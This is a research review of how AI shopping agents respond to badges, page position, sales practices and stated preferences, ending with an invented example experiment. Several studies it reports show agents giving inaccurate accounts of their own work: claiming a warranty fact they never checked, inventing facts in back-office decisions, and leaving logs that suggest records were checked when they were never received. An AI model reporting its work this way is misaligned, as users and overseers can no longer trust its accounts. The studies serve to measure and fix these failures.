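The group that ran the basket-game experiments with language models also built ABxLab, a system that edits a web page before an agent sees it. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 17 models in a simulated online shop. Each agent started with two product pages open in separate tabs and had to add the best product to the cart. It could click, scroll and switch tabs, but could take at most ten actions.

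The researchers used 50 pairs of products. The products in each pair came from the same category, and their customer ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100 and their prices by at most 50 percent. Each pair appeared without an added message, with a message on the first product, and with a message on the second. The ten messages included "This product is a best seller!", an offer of free shipping, and a warning that a newer version was available.

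The researchers then repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and again with the same pairs after editing the prices to match. They ran more than 80,000 trials in total. For comparison, 30 people each made 50 choices among the original pairs.

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen, for seven of the models and for people.

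| | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, ratings equal | Message | Message, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 65.6 | 6.4 | −6.4 | 23.9 | 41.5 |
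| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested | 9.9 | not tested |

The most effective message was that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came second. It added 58 points for goods such as cheese and cookies when ratings and prices were equal, and still added 49 for goods that few households need two of, such as mirrors and projectors.

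Some models also reacted strongly to viewing order. GPT-4.1 Nano had an 89-point preference for the product it viewed first and barely responded to anything else. When ratings were equal, most other models leaned towards the second product. The direction also depended on the set-up, as GPT-5 favoured the first product by 17 points in the original pairs but avoided it by 31 points in a smaller test with three products.

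People reacted much less than most models, and only the effect of the messages was statistically significant. But an average over 30 people can hide strong individual preferences. If half of them always bought the cheaper product and the other half always bought the more expensive one, the average effect of price would be zero. Repeated runs of one model don't combine different people's preferences in this way, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much more sensitive the models are than any one person.

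### Does price take over when ratings are equal?

Cherep and colleagues suggest that many agents use ratings first, then prices, and then messages, which would be close to lexicographic choice. The results for o3 fit this well. Price had a very large effect when ratings were equal but little effect when they differed, and the messages gained most of their influence once both ratings and prices were equal.

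But a buyer who adds up weighted scores could produce the same results. If a higher rating is worth 3 points and a lower price is worth 1, the buyer picks the better-rated product whenever ratings differ and the cheaper one when ratings are equal.

The size of the differences is better evidence. In a further test, the researchers varied how much cheaper one product was. A clearly cheaper product was chosen more often, but additional savings made little difference. Under weighted adding, a larger saving should count for more, so this result favours a lexicographic rule.

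Not every model followed the pattern. Equal ratings didn't make GPT-4.1 Mini choose the cheaper product, and price had less effect on Claude Sonnet 4. The pairs with equal ratings contained different products from the original pairs and could be further apart in price, which may explain part of the change for the other models. The rise in the effect of messages is more reliable because the researchers kept the same pairs and matched their prices.

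### Eight products on one page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested a layout more like a page of search results. Their mock shop, ACES, showed eight products in two rows of four. The model received a screenshot and had to pick something suitable for a typical person, since the user had given no requirements. For each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines, the researchers created 500 random versions of the page by shuffling the products and badges and changing the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews.

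They then used the purchases to estimate a choice model. Each product has a score *U*, the sum of points for its position, badges, price, rating and number of reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The chance of buying a product is proportional to e^*U*.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product with a 10 percent chance of being bought has odds of 1 to 9. With the badge, its odds are 2.9 to 9, or a 24 percent chance.

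The next table shows what happens to a product that starts with a 10 percent chance. The figures for the top row and the higher price were calculated from the published estimates.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 9% | 8% | 8% |
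| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Price 10 percent higher | 9% | 9% | 8% |

All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the second column of the top row 27 percent of the time and the one at the bottom right 4.5 percent of the time.

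The researchers also ran tests with one right answer, in which eight listings were identical except that one was cheaper or had a higher rating. All three models nearly always chose the listing with a 10 percent discount. GPT-4.1 missed a 1 percent discount 9 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed a rating advantage of 0.1 stars 29 percent of the time. GPT-4o, an older model, missed the rating advantage 72 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent for random picks.

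In some explanations of these errors, the model treated all the listings as identical, so it may have misread the screenshot. In others, it mentioned the better offer but dismissed it as a display error or an outdated listing. Nothing in this test favoured the other seven products, so choosing one was an error, even though a difference of 0.1 stars may mean little in a real shop.

### The same products without pictures

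To test whether the position effects came from reading a screenshot, Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain data list and no images. Being first in the list instead of last multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 7.5 for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 2.9 for GPT-4.1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best position was third, which doubled the odds. The "Overall Pick" badge had a larger effect than it did on the page, raising a 10 percent chance of being chosen to between 56 and 73 percent. Giving agents structured data instead of web pages would therefore not be enough to remove these effects.

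Telling the models to ignore position didn't remove position effects either. In the plain list, the instruction reduced the effect of being listed first only slightly for Claude Sonnet 4 and by about a third for GPT-4.1. On the page, it made no statistically significant difference for these two models.

The ABxLab and ACES results all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and position effects can change with an update. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash chose products in the bottom row slightly more often, while its replacement chose products in the top row more often.

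*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), a hotel experiment that included some newer models, found less reliance on position. It had 28 models choose among New York hotels and presented every choice in two orders. Five small open models chose the first hotel 88 to 100 percent of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the hotels' attributes, though some still tended to choose hotels earlier or later in the list.

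Models that read the attributes still made different choices. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. At a nightly rate of $250, GPT-5.4's choices implied a value of $107 for one extra point on a ten-point review scale, and Phi-4 Mini's implied $1,071. Kireyev cites studies of human guests that put the value between $0 and about $61. But these studies used different methods, and the amounts for models depend heavily on the prompt. When Phi-4 Mini had to reason before answering, the value dropped from $1,020 to $147.

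Brand names also had some influence. Eleven of the 23 models preferred all five large hotel chains to independent hotels with similar prices and quality, and seven still did after Kireyev accounted for neighbourhoods.

### What the models say decided it

Freedman and Toni fitted an equation to AI models' choices. It predicted 80.4 percent of new choices, compared with 69 percent when every attribute was weighted equally. However, the models named the attribute with the largest weight only 61.0 percent of the time.

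When two attributes are almost equally influential, naming the second is hardly a mistake. Models named an attribute other than the strongest 42 percent of the time in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the top two, compared with 11 percent in the quarter with the largest gap.

The researchers changed the options to test whether the attribute the model named or the one the equation identified had more influence. Suppose a model prefers drug A to drug B and names durability as the reason, but the equation identifies safety. The researchers can remove safety from both descriptions or set it to medium for both drugs. If the model then switches to B, safety probably mattered. They can do the same with durability and compare the results.

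They had 314 cases in which the two attributes differed, from three combinations of model and topic.

| Change | Choice switched after changing the equation's attribute | Choice switched after changing the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped from both options | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

The equation therefore identified the more influential attribute more often than the model's own answer did. Some of the switches would probably have happened anyway, because two answers to the same problem agreed only 73 percent of the time across the experiment when the researchers varied the presentation order and sampled repeatedly. This random variation affects both columns, so the gap between them is more informative than either percentage alone.

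The models were fairly small, dated from 2025, and did not choose between ordinary shop products. The ABxLab results are a similar reason to be cautious about explanations. When Cherep and colleagues had GPT-4o analyse the agents' written reasoning, the attributes it found broadly matched the measured effects, but the order of rating, price and message was hard to see. The researchers trusted the changes in choices more than the written reasoning.

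### When using a cue is reasonable

An agent's reliance on ratings and badges may be reasonable. The ABxLab agents had to find "the best product", and the ACES models had to use their own judgement. Someone asked to buy good headphones for a stranger might sensibly choose the better-rated pair or the one that experts recommend. Customer ratings can be useful when the buyer has little other information, although they are a rather poor guide to measured quality.

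A cue is reasonable evidence if it gives the buyer relevant information that the listing doesn't already provide. If the user wants the longest battery life and the listings give it in hours, a best-seller badge adds no useful information.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, tested whether models distinguish relevant cues from irrelevant ones. They raised the price of a product with a cue until a model chose it only half the time. This measures how much extra the model will pay for the cue, which can't be determined from choice rates at equal prices. At equal prices, GPT-4o always chose headphones described as a best-selling model with over 10,000 buyers, and it nearly always chose headphones described with an extra neutral sentence. But it would pay 12.9 percent more for the best seller and only 2.0 percent more for the neutral sentence.

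Large effects in the matched ABxLab pairs may therefore be less serious than they look. When ratings and prices are equal, the buyer loses nothing on either by following a message, and even a weak preference can decide every choice.

GPT-4o also responded to whether an endorsement was relevant. It would pay 21.6 percent more for a coffee machine recommended by relevant experts, but only 1.9 percent more for one recommended by audio experts. This is sensible if the recommendation is honest, but a model can't check that from a single sentence written by the seller.

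GPT-4o's response to wording is harder to defend. It would pay 22.3 percent more for headphones with the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than for a matched pair with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", although both sentences state the same return rate. Llama-3.3-70B showed no such preference, so Buecheler and colleagues warn against assuming that one model's weaknesses apply to another. Most of the models they tested, including GPT-4o, are well behind current ones.

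Position still affected the ACES models' choices when the prompt told them to ignore it and judge only the listed facts. Without that instruction, relying on position could be reasonable, because a real shop may put its best products first and the models weren't told that the researchers had shuffled the page.

### When the user states a preference

In another ABxLab experiment, six models received a short description of the user. If the user was described as distrusting expert recommendations, the effect of expert messages almost disappeared. If the user was described as highly valuing them, the models followed the messages nearly every time and mostly ignored price and rating. When the description mentioned a tight budget or a desire for highly rated products, that preference also became the main influence on the models' choices.

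Cherep and colleagues compare the effect of a stated preference to a switch, because the preference largely replaced the other considerations instead of changing their weights. Such a strong response could be a problem for users, since someone who values expert advice may still not want to pay much more for a recommended product.

The three main ACES models also almost always followed the user's request for a particular brand or colour, or a budget that only one product met. The only errors came from Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the wrong colour 3.8 percent of the time. The "Overall Pick" badge had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 when they were told that the user was price sensitive and instructed to ignore position.

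The position effect also got smaller. By a calculation from the published estimates, moving a product to the top row had previously offset a 105 percent price increase for Claude Sonnet 4 and a 97 percent increase for GPT-4.1. With the new prompt, it offset increases of only 11 and 7 percent. A user who cares about price can therefore avoid most of the position effect by telling the model that price matters.

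A user's wording can also affect a model's choice without naming a product attribute. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between standard and premium products. On average, a model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested pleasure, such as a deserved treat, as when it suggested a practical purchase.

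According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, people in the first situation care more about quality and less about price. The researchers tested whether this was also true of ten of the models by varying price and quality separately. Only 26 percent of the combinations of model and wording showed both changes. A prompt can therefore lead a model to buy the premium product without producing both of the changes the theory predicts for people.

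In the ABxLab and ACES tests of stated preferences, the relevant price, rating, colour or message was usually easy to see. An agent that buys the cheaper product when both prices are in view might still not scroll down to compare battery life. Most ABxLab agents decided quickly and scrolled little, so they could easily have missed facts further down the page.

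## Records of AI agents searching whole online stores

An agent shopping in a whole online store has to find products before it can compare them, and no single page shows every fact about them. A result list might give the price and rating of each pair of headphones, while battery life and warranty appear only on the product pages. The facts missing from the list are like closed cells on an information board, so a log of the agent's searches, page visits and purchases works much like the log of a board.

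Visiting a product page in an online store shows most of the product's attributes at once, like opening most of a row on an information board, so page visits look alternative-wise whatever rule the agent follows. Sorting does the opposite, because an agent that sorts by weight learns how all the products compare on weight without visiting any of their pages. A search index based only on page visits would mostly reflect the design of the site.

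### Decoys that match in the list

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebStep, a set of 1,800 tasks on ten imitation websites. One site is a shop, and others are for booking rooms, ordering food or reading email. A program behind each site controls what every page shows and logs each attribute it reveals to the agent. In the shop, the product list shows 12 attributes and the product pages add another 12.

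Exactly one item satisfies each request. Many tasks include decoys, which match the right item in the list but differ in a detail shown only on their own pages. A decoy might have the same title, price and category but a different seller.

WebStep measures coverage, the share of task-relevant facts that an agent has found by the time it commits to a choice. These include every fact that might help, so an agent can succeed without finding them all.

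| Agent | Coverage, all sites | Success, all sites | Coverage, shop | Success, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 85.3% | 100.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 82.7% | 99.6% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 89.1% | 58.2% | 97.2% | 56.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 80.3% | 37.1% | 79.6% | 16.7% |
| Fara-7B | 76.4% | 35.7% | 93.0% | 37.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 79.5% | 34.4% | 74.0% | 12.8% |

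Agents that uncovered more of the relevant facts generally succeeded more often, but in the shop Fara uncovered 93 percent of them and completed only 38 percent of the tasks. Some failures came after the search. The last product page Claude viewed before committing was the right one in 99 percent of shop tasks, yet Claude failed about one in six of those tasks. Fara ended on the right page only 48 percent of the time.

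Coverage may also overstate what the agents read. WebStep appears to count every fact on a page as found once the agent opens the page, even if the agent would have to scroll down to see it. Five of the six agents kept only their last three to five screenshots, so they could lose a fact from an earlier page unless they had written it down.

The decoys were hard for the smaller agents. With one decoy, Fara ended its search on the right item 64 percent of the time, and with three decoys, 33 percent. Picking at random from the right item and its decoys would give 50 and 25 percent. Claude's rate fell only from 99 to 90 percent.

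### Buying before checking

To find where runs go wrong, Chung and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of the same task up to the last point they had in common. If the failed run ended the task there and the successful one kept going, they called the failure a premature commit. The next steps of the successful run, which the failed one skipped, were mostly opening items and moving between pages.

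In one failed task, UI-TARS had to buy a women's dress with a two-year warranty. It opened a dress from the search results and added it to the cart without scrolling down to the warranty, but wrote in its reasoning that the dress came with a two-year warranty.

The same agent was more careful when it had to find a camping product weighing 0.3 pounds. The first product it opened, a sleeping bag, weighed exactly that, but the agent checked the other two products in the list before buying the bag. Chung and colleagues present this as a good example of thorough search, but the extra checks couldn't have shown that the bag failed the requirement. They would have been essential if the user had asked for the lightest product.

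Agents may also stop early when sellers send them offers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where businesses send proposals to customers' agents, every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first proposal without waiting to compare it with another.

Whether agents search less than people depends on the measure. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, logged 40 people shopping on Amazon with its chatbot Rufus, then gave their profiles and tasks to agents. The agents opened more of the recommended products per session (1.9 compared with 1.2), but people clicked about twice as often overall. An agent and a person chose the same product in only 1.3 percent of cases.

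### When the store favours other products

Stopping early does more harm if the store controls what the agent sees first. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nine imitation marketplaces. Each request combines fixed requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, with preferences, such as low weight and long battery life. One of the products that meet the requirements is the best on every preference, so an agent that finds it doesn't have to trade one preference against another.

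Agents attempted each task in two versions of the same store, one with eight common sales practices and one without them. The products, prices and other facts were identical, and neither version contained anything false. The practices promoted a random set of products that never included the best one.

Five models each attempted 52 tasks three times in both versions of the store. They bought the best product in 78.6 percent of runs without the practices and 17.3 percent with them. They bought one of six promoted products in 62.8 percent of runs, compared with 1.3 percent when the store didn't promote those six. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is a stress test. The same behaviour would do less harm in a store that promoted its best products.

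The researchers also switched on one practice at a time for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, at low reasoning effort. The table shows how many times it bought the best product in 60 runs.

| Practice switched on | Best product bought |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Sponsored slots near the top | 38 |
| Ranking that favours promoted products | 45 |
| Part of the price shown late | 50 |
| Preselected extras and bundles | 54 |
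| Discount labels and reference prices | 56 |
| Extra steps for some choices | 57 |
| Trust badges and prominent reviews | 58 |
| Low-stock and popularity messages | 59 |
| All eight | 31 |

Badges and popularity messages reduced successful purchases by only one or two, which could be chance. This fits the finding that badges matter less when the user has stated what they want. Placement reduced them much more. In the ACES tests, position affected choices among eight products all in view, but in a full store it can also determine which products an agent looks at.

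### Newer models and more reasoning

On the 20 tasks in CAVEAT's general store, newer models resisted the eight practices better. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 never bought the best product, GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol bought it 51.7 percent of the time. High effort raised Sol's rate to 90.0 percent. GPT-5.5 rose to 50.0 percent at medium effort but did not improve further at high effort.

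An agent can score low even when the store doesn't mislead it. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, never bought the best product either, but it bought a promoted one in only 13 percent of runs, so it seems to have failed mostly for other reasons.

Sol's gains from reasoning disappeared in a much larger catalogue, which had 2,112 products on 88 pages, compared with about 70 in the standard tasks. At high effort, Sol bought the best product in 90 percent of runs without the sales practices and in none of the 50 runs with them. In all 50 failures, it stopped on the first page, after seeing at most about 1 percent of the catalogue.

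The best product was never on the first page of the default order, even in the neutral store without the practices, so Sol must have turned pages, sorted or filtered to succeed there so often. Sol could therefore search a catalogue of this size, but it stopped sooner when promoted products filled the first page.

### Why a sponsored product wins

Li and colleagues read 200 logs, identified three recurring weaknesses, and tested each by changing the store or the request. The first weakness was that agents tended to stop searching too soon. To test this, the researchers ran 60 episodes with an inferior product in its normal place in the results and 60 with it in a sponsored slot near the top. Agents visited the product in 45 episodes when it was in its normal place and never bought it. When it was sponsored, they visited it in all 60 episodes and bought it 48 times.

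The extra 15 visits can't account for 48 purchases. Li and colleagues conclude that prominence changes how agents treat a product after they have seen it. Agents may take a sponsored slot as a sign of quality, but a satisficing agent that starts at the top could produce the same numbers even if it ignores the label. Counting how often agents visited the best product in each condition would help separate these explanations.

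### Word order decides the trade-off

Agents also gave some preferences a priority that the user had not stated. In the large catalogue, Li and colleagues asked Sol for a product that was best on two preferences, such as low weight and long battery life for a laptop, and reversed the order of the preferences in half of the runs.

Sol never found the product that was best on both preferences. Of the products it had inspected, it bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 runs when the preferences were listed in one order, and in 41 of 50 when the order was reversed. In its written reasons, it also described that preference as the user's priority.

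This resembles lexicographic choice, with the wording of the request setting the order of the attributes. Once the agent had stopped searching, it needed some tiebreaker, and people do sometimes mention what matters most to them first. Stopping was the more serious mistake, because further search would have turned up a product that required no trade-off.

### A price that appears late

Li and colleagues identified 23 failed episodes in which an agent found the best product but rejected it because of a fact that the agent misread, forgot or misjudged. Most often, the agent confused the list price with the price the user would have to pay.

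To test this weakness, the researchers showed the price of a product's basic version in the result list and the price of the version the user needed only on the product page. Suppose laptop A costs $850 in the list but $1,000 with enough memory, and laptop B costs $900 with enough memory included. An agent looking for the cheapest suitable laptop should buy B, even though A looks cheaper in the list.

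In 35 of 60 episodes, GPT-5.6 Terra, a model between Luna and Sol, bought the product whose real price appeared only after the list. The agent could have corrected its comparison, because the real price was always available before purchase. In information-board terms, it treated the price as a cell the list had already opened, when that cell was still closed.

### Fixing the objective and checking before buying

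Li and colleagues used these findings to build a remedy with two parts. Before browsing, the model writes down the user's requirements, preferences and any stated priorities in a list that stays fixed. Before buying, the agent can call a checking tool, which approves a product only if the agent has covered the available options and resolved every fact the decision depends on.

They compared this with putting similar advice in the prompt. The table shows how often each agent bought the best product when all eight sales practices were switched on.

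| Agent and catalogue | No help | Advice in the prompt | Fixed objective and checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort, about 70 products | 11.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort, 2,112 products | 0.0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, about 70 products | 0.0% | not tested | 4.2% |

The advice made agents take 1.9 times as many steps, and the full remedy 2.3 times, so longer searches alone probably don't explain the difference. In the large catalogue, the checking tool alone reached 66.7 percent and the fixed objective alone 6.7 percent. Each percentage comes from only 15 runs, but the gap is large. Some agents also searched more widely before calling the tool, apparently because they knew it was there.

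The remedy barely helped Qwen3.5-27B, which succeeded in 2 of 48 runs. After Li and colleagues trained it on examples and corrections from Sol, it succeeded in 11 of 48. A small model evidently needs to be taught the procedure as well as given the tool.

The tool also suits this benchmark unusually well, because every task has one product that is best on all the stated preferences and the scoring doesn't penalize extra searching. A real user might not want an agent to go through 2,112 laptops to save a few grams, and might still have to choose between weight and battery life. Still, the agents without help missed more than small improvements. On a scale where the best product scores 1, their failed purchases in the standard tasks averaged about 0.11 with the sales practices switched on.

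### A loaded page may not have been used

As on an information board, a logged lookup doesn't prove that the agent used the fact. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *From Evidence to Action*, which covers agents that do tasks such as issuing refunds and updating records. They made one decisive record unavailable to test whether evidence affected what three agents did.

The agents acted less often without the record, but still went ahead in 66 of 129 episodes. In 65 of those 66, the log included a request to the tool that should have supplied the record. Someone counting requests would conclude that the agents had checked the record, though they never received it. The same mistake could happen with a shopping log that recorded a click on a warranty tab that failed to load.

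An agent's written account of its search isn't a safe substitute for the log. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks that included refund and fraud decisions in a store's back office. A program checked factual claims in the models' reasoning against the pages they had visited and the known facts of each case, and found invented facts in 12.6 percent of the runs. A log can expose a claim about a page the agent never opened, but it is less useful when the agent opened the page but missed the relevant line, as may happen with a long list of specifications.

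*Delivered, Not Used* (2026), a study of agents' memory, uses a judge to examine what an agent received, what it already had and what it did next. The judge must also consider other explanations for the agent's actions. In shopping, this method could show that an agent rejected a laptop right after opening the page that lists its weight, but the same page might also list the price, which could explain the rejection.

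Li and colleagues gave their products invented names, so agents couldn't choose based on specifications or reputations remembered from training. Logs from real stores don't have this safeguard.

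## How to test a model for reliance on surface cues

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for the quietest blender under $80, and the agent buys one with a "Best seller" badge. If that blender is also the quietest in that price range, the purchase doesn't show whether the agent compared noise levels or followed the badge. The experiment proposed below would distinguish between these two explanations. All the results given for it are invented.

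The agent chooses among three blenders. It can see each blender's brand, its position on the page and any badge, but the last four columns stay closed until the agent opens them.

| | Brand | Badge | Noise | Final price | Jar size | Cord length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blender A | Torvane | | 76 dB | $74 | 1.5 l | 90 cm |
| Blender B | Melsk | Best seller | 84 dB | $69 | 1.7 l | 100 cm |
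| Blender C | Quorrin | | 70 dB | $93 | 1.4 l | 110 cm |

The right purchase is A. C is quieter but over budget, so an agent that checks noise but not price would choose it. Chung and colleagues put similar decoys in their shop. An agent needs only four cells to choose correctly: the noise of A and B, and the final price of A and C. Jar size and cord length are irrelevant to the request and serve as a comparison.

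The badge sits on A in half the trials and on B in the other half, so it is on the wrong product half the time. The order of the blenders is random. The experiment also needs many such boards, with different names and figures, because a cue's effect can vary between products. Buecheler and colleagues ran thousands of trials on only six pairs of headphones, and the price premium that offset one best-seller claim ranged from 10 percent to more than 26 percent depending on the pair. More trials on the same six pairs would not have shown how the claim works on other products.

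### Three ways to deliver the facts

Each board appears in three arms of the experiment:

- **Free search.** The agent opens cells one at a time by calling a function, and buys when it likes.
- **Forced reveal.** The program opens six cells and the agent must then buy without opening more. In a random half of these trials the cells are noise and final price, and in the other half they are jar size and cord length.
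- **Everything visible.** The agent gets the full table at the start.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, used a similar comparison to study when models should search the web or use a calculator. Each model answered the same questions without the tool, with the tool required, and with a free choice. When describing people, places and other things that real users had asked about, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.61 without web search and 0.76 when it had to search. When it could choose, it searched 30 percent of the time and scored 0.72. The free-choice score alone would not have shown that the model was missing useful searches.

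Requiring a model to look things up can also make its answers worse. One model accurately described sky blue as a colour, then searched the web and wrote a less accurate paragraph about an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. In the blender test, the everything-visible arm helps to detect such problems because it provides the same facts without a lookup. It also accounts for the possibility that a model gives a fact more weight because it searched for it, as Kim and Hedgcock found in people.

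Forced reveal is easy to build. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cookbook*, a developer can make the model call a particular tool, so the researcher only has to write a tool that returns six preset cells. The jar and cord cells keep the two halves of this arm alike in format and length. Chandramouli and Gernand had no such control when they compared no cards with two.

### Why the agent's own lookups can't establish cause

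Forced reveal is more reliable than comparing the free-search trials in which the agent looked with those in which it didn't, because whatever led the agent to look may also affect how it uses the facts.

Suppose half the users mention a baby asleep next door and half mention noise only in passing. In this made-up example, agents that don't check the noise level buy the right blender 40 percent of the time for both groups. When the request mentions the baby, agents check the noise level 80 percent of the time, and checking raises their success rate to 95 percent. When the request mentions noise only in passing, they check 20 percent of the time, and checking raises their success rate only to 60 percent, because they often base the choice on something else.

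Agents that looked would then be right 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88 percent of the time, against 40 percent for the rest, which suggests that looking adds 48 points. If every agent had to look, the average gain would be (55 + 20) / 2 = 37.5 points. The simple comparison overstates the gain because most of the lookups came from agents that would use them well.

A researcher who knew about the baby could analyse the two kinds of request separately. But a model's answers also vary from run to run. In one run it may start with a plan to compare noise levels, which could lead it both to open the noise cells and to rely on them. No list of background variables will reliably capture such plans. In the forced-reveal arm, a random draw decides which cells open, so the model's plans can't affect which facts it sees.

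### Swapping the badge and swapping the fact

Two changes to the board measure what influences the purchase. The badge swap moves the badge from A to B and keeps every fact the same. The fact swap leaves the badge in place and exchanges the noise levels of A and B, which makes B the right purchase. The fact swap can affect the agent's choice only if the agent sees the noise cells. Removing an attribute, as Freedman and Toni did, would make the request impossible to answer.

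*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) offers a medical precedent for the fact swap. Researchers changed patients' records, which six models could read only by requesting one section at a time. The models made seven or eight requests per case and retrieved much the same information, yet the best of them scored only 0.273 for its response to the changes. Counting requests would have made all six look thorough and missed how poorly they responded to the changes.

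Together, the swaps give four versions of each board. In the invented experiment, the agent makes one purchase from each version of 100 boards under each of four conditions, for 1,600 purchases in total. The table shows how often the agent bought A.

| Condition | Badge on A, A quieter | Badge on B, A quieter | Badge on A, B quieter | Badge on B, B quieter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free search | 89 | 60 | 36 | 7 |
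| Forced: noise and price | 98 | 84 | 16 | 2 |
| Forced: jar and cord | 77 | 13 | 75 | 15 |
| Everything visible | 99 | 90 | 10 | 1 |

Each effect is an average of two differences. For free search,

badge effect = [(89 − 60) + (36 − 7)] / 2 = 29 points

noise effect = [(89 − 36) + (60 − 7)] / 2 = 53 points

To find the uncertainty, the researcher calculates the same effect for each board separately. A board scores 1 for the badge if the agent bought A whenever A had the badge and never otherwise. In the invented free-search data, 12 boards score 1, 41 score 0.5, 40 score 0 and 7 score −0.5. The average is 0.29 and the standard deviation is 0.40, so

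standard error = 0.40 / √100 = 0.04

The 95 percent interval is 29 ± 1.96 × 4, or about 21 to 37 points. Each board gets one score so that four purchases from the same board don't count as four independent pieces of evidence. The other intervals are calculated the same way.

| Condition | Badge effect | Noise effect |
|---|---|---|
| Free search | 29 (21 to 37) | 53 (46 to 60) |
| Forced: noise and price | 14 (8 to 20) | 82 (77 to 87) |
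| Forced: jar and cord | 62 (54 to 70) | 0 (−6 to 6) |
| Everything visible | 9 (5 to 13) | 89 (85 to 93) |

When the agent gets only jar sizes and cord lengths, the badge adds 62 percentage points to a blender's chance of being bought. The noise effect should be about zero, since the agent never learns the noise levels. A clear effect would mean that something else on the board let the agent infer them.

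When the agent sees noise and price, the badge effect falls from 62 points to 14. Because the program chose the cells at random, the researcher can attribute the 48-point drop to revealing those facts. The remaining 14 points show that the badge still changes some purchases even when the agent has all the information it needs.

### Looked and used, looked and ignored

The free-search log can show at what point the badge influences the agent's choice. Only the 200 trials with the badge on the wrong blender are useful for this, because when the badge is on the right one, following the badge and choosing correctly lead to the same purchase. In these trials, "looked" means that the agent opened the four cells needed to identify the right blender.

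| | Bought the right blender | Bought the badged blender |
|---|---|---|
| Looked | 108 (looked and used) | 12 (looked and ignored) |
| Did not look | 12 (guessed right) | 60 (followed the cue) |

In the remaining eight trials, the agent bought C without a full search. Partial searches are worth counting separately, because an agent that opened the noise cells but skipped the prices made a different mistake from one that opened nothing.

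The names of the four groups are slightly too definite, because an agent could open the cells, ignore them and still pick the right blender by luck. Among agents that didn't look, one bought the right blender for every five that bought the badged one. If agents that looked but ignored the facts chose in the same ratio, the 12 in the table would suggest that about two of the 108 also ignored the facts.

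Most of the badge's effect comes from trials in which the agent didn't look at the facts. In those trials, it bought the badged blender 75 percent of the time and the other one within budget 15 percent of the time, a difference of 60 points. These trials make up 40 percent of the total, so they contribute 24 of the 29 points in the overall effect. Getting this agent to search more would therefore help it more than teaching it to weigh facts better. If most failures came from trials in which the agent looked at the facts but ignored them, more searching would do little.

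A test in which the badge was always on the correct blender would not reveal the problem, because the invented agent succeeds in 178 of those 200 trials, including 60 in which it never looked.

The forced-reveal arm can also be used to check the comparison between agents that chose to look and those that didn't. With the badge on the wrong blender, agents that looked were right 90 percent of the time, and those that didn't were right 15 percent of the time. In the forced-reveal arm, with the badge on B and A quieter, agents were right 84 percent of the time with the facts and 13 percent without them. The two gaps, 75 and 71 points, happen to be close, but a researcher with only the free-search arm couldn't have known that.

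### Adapting the test to a language model

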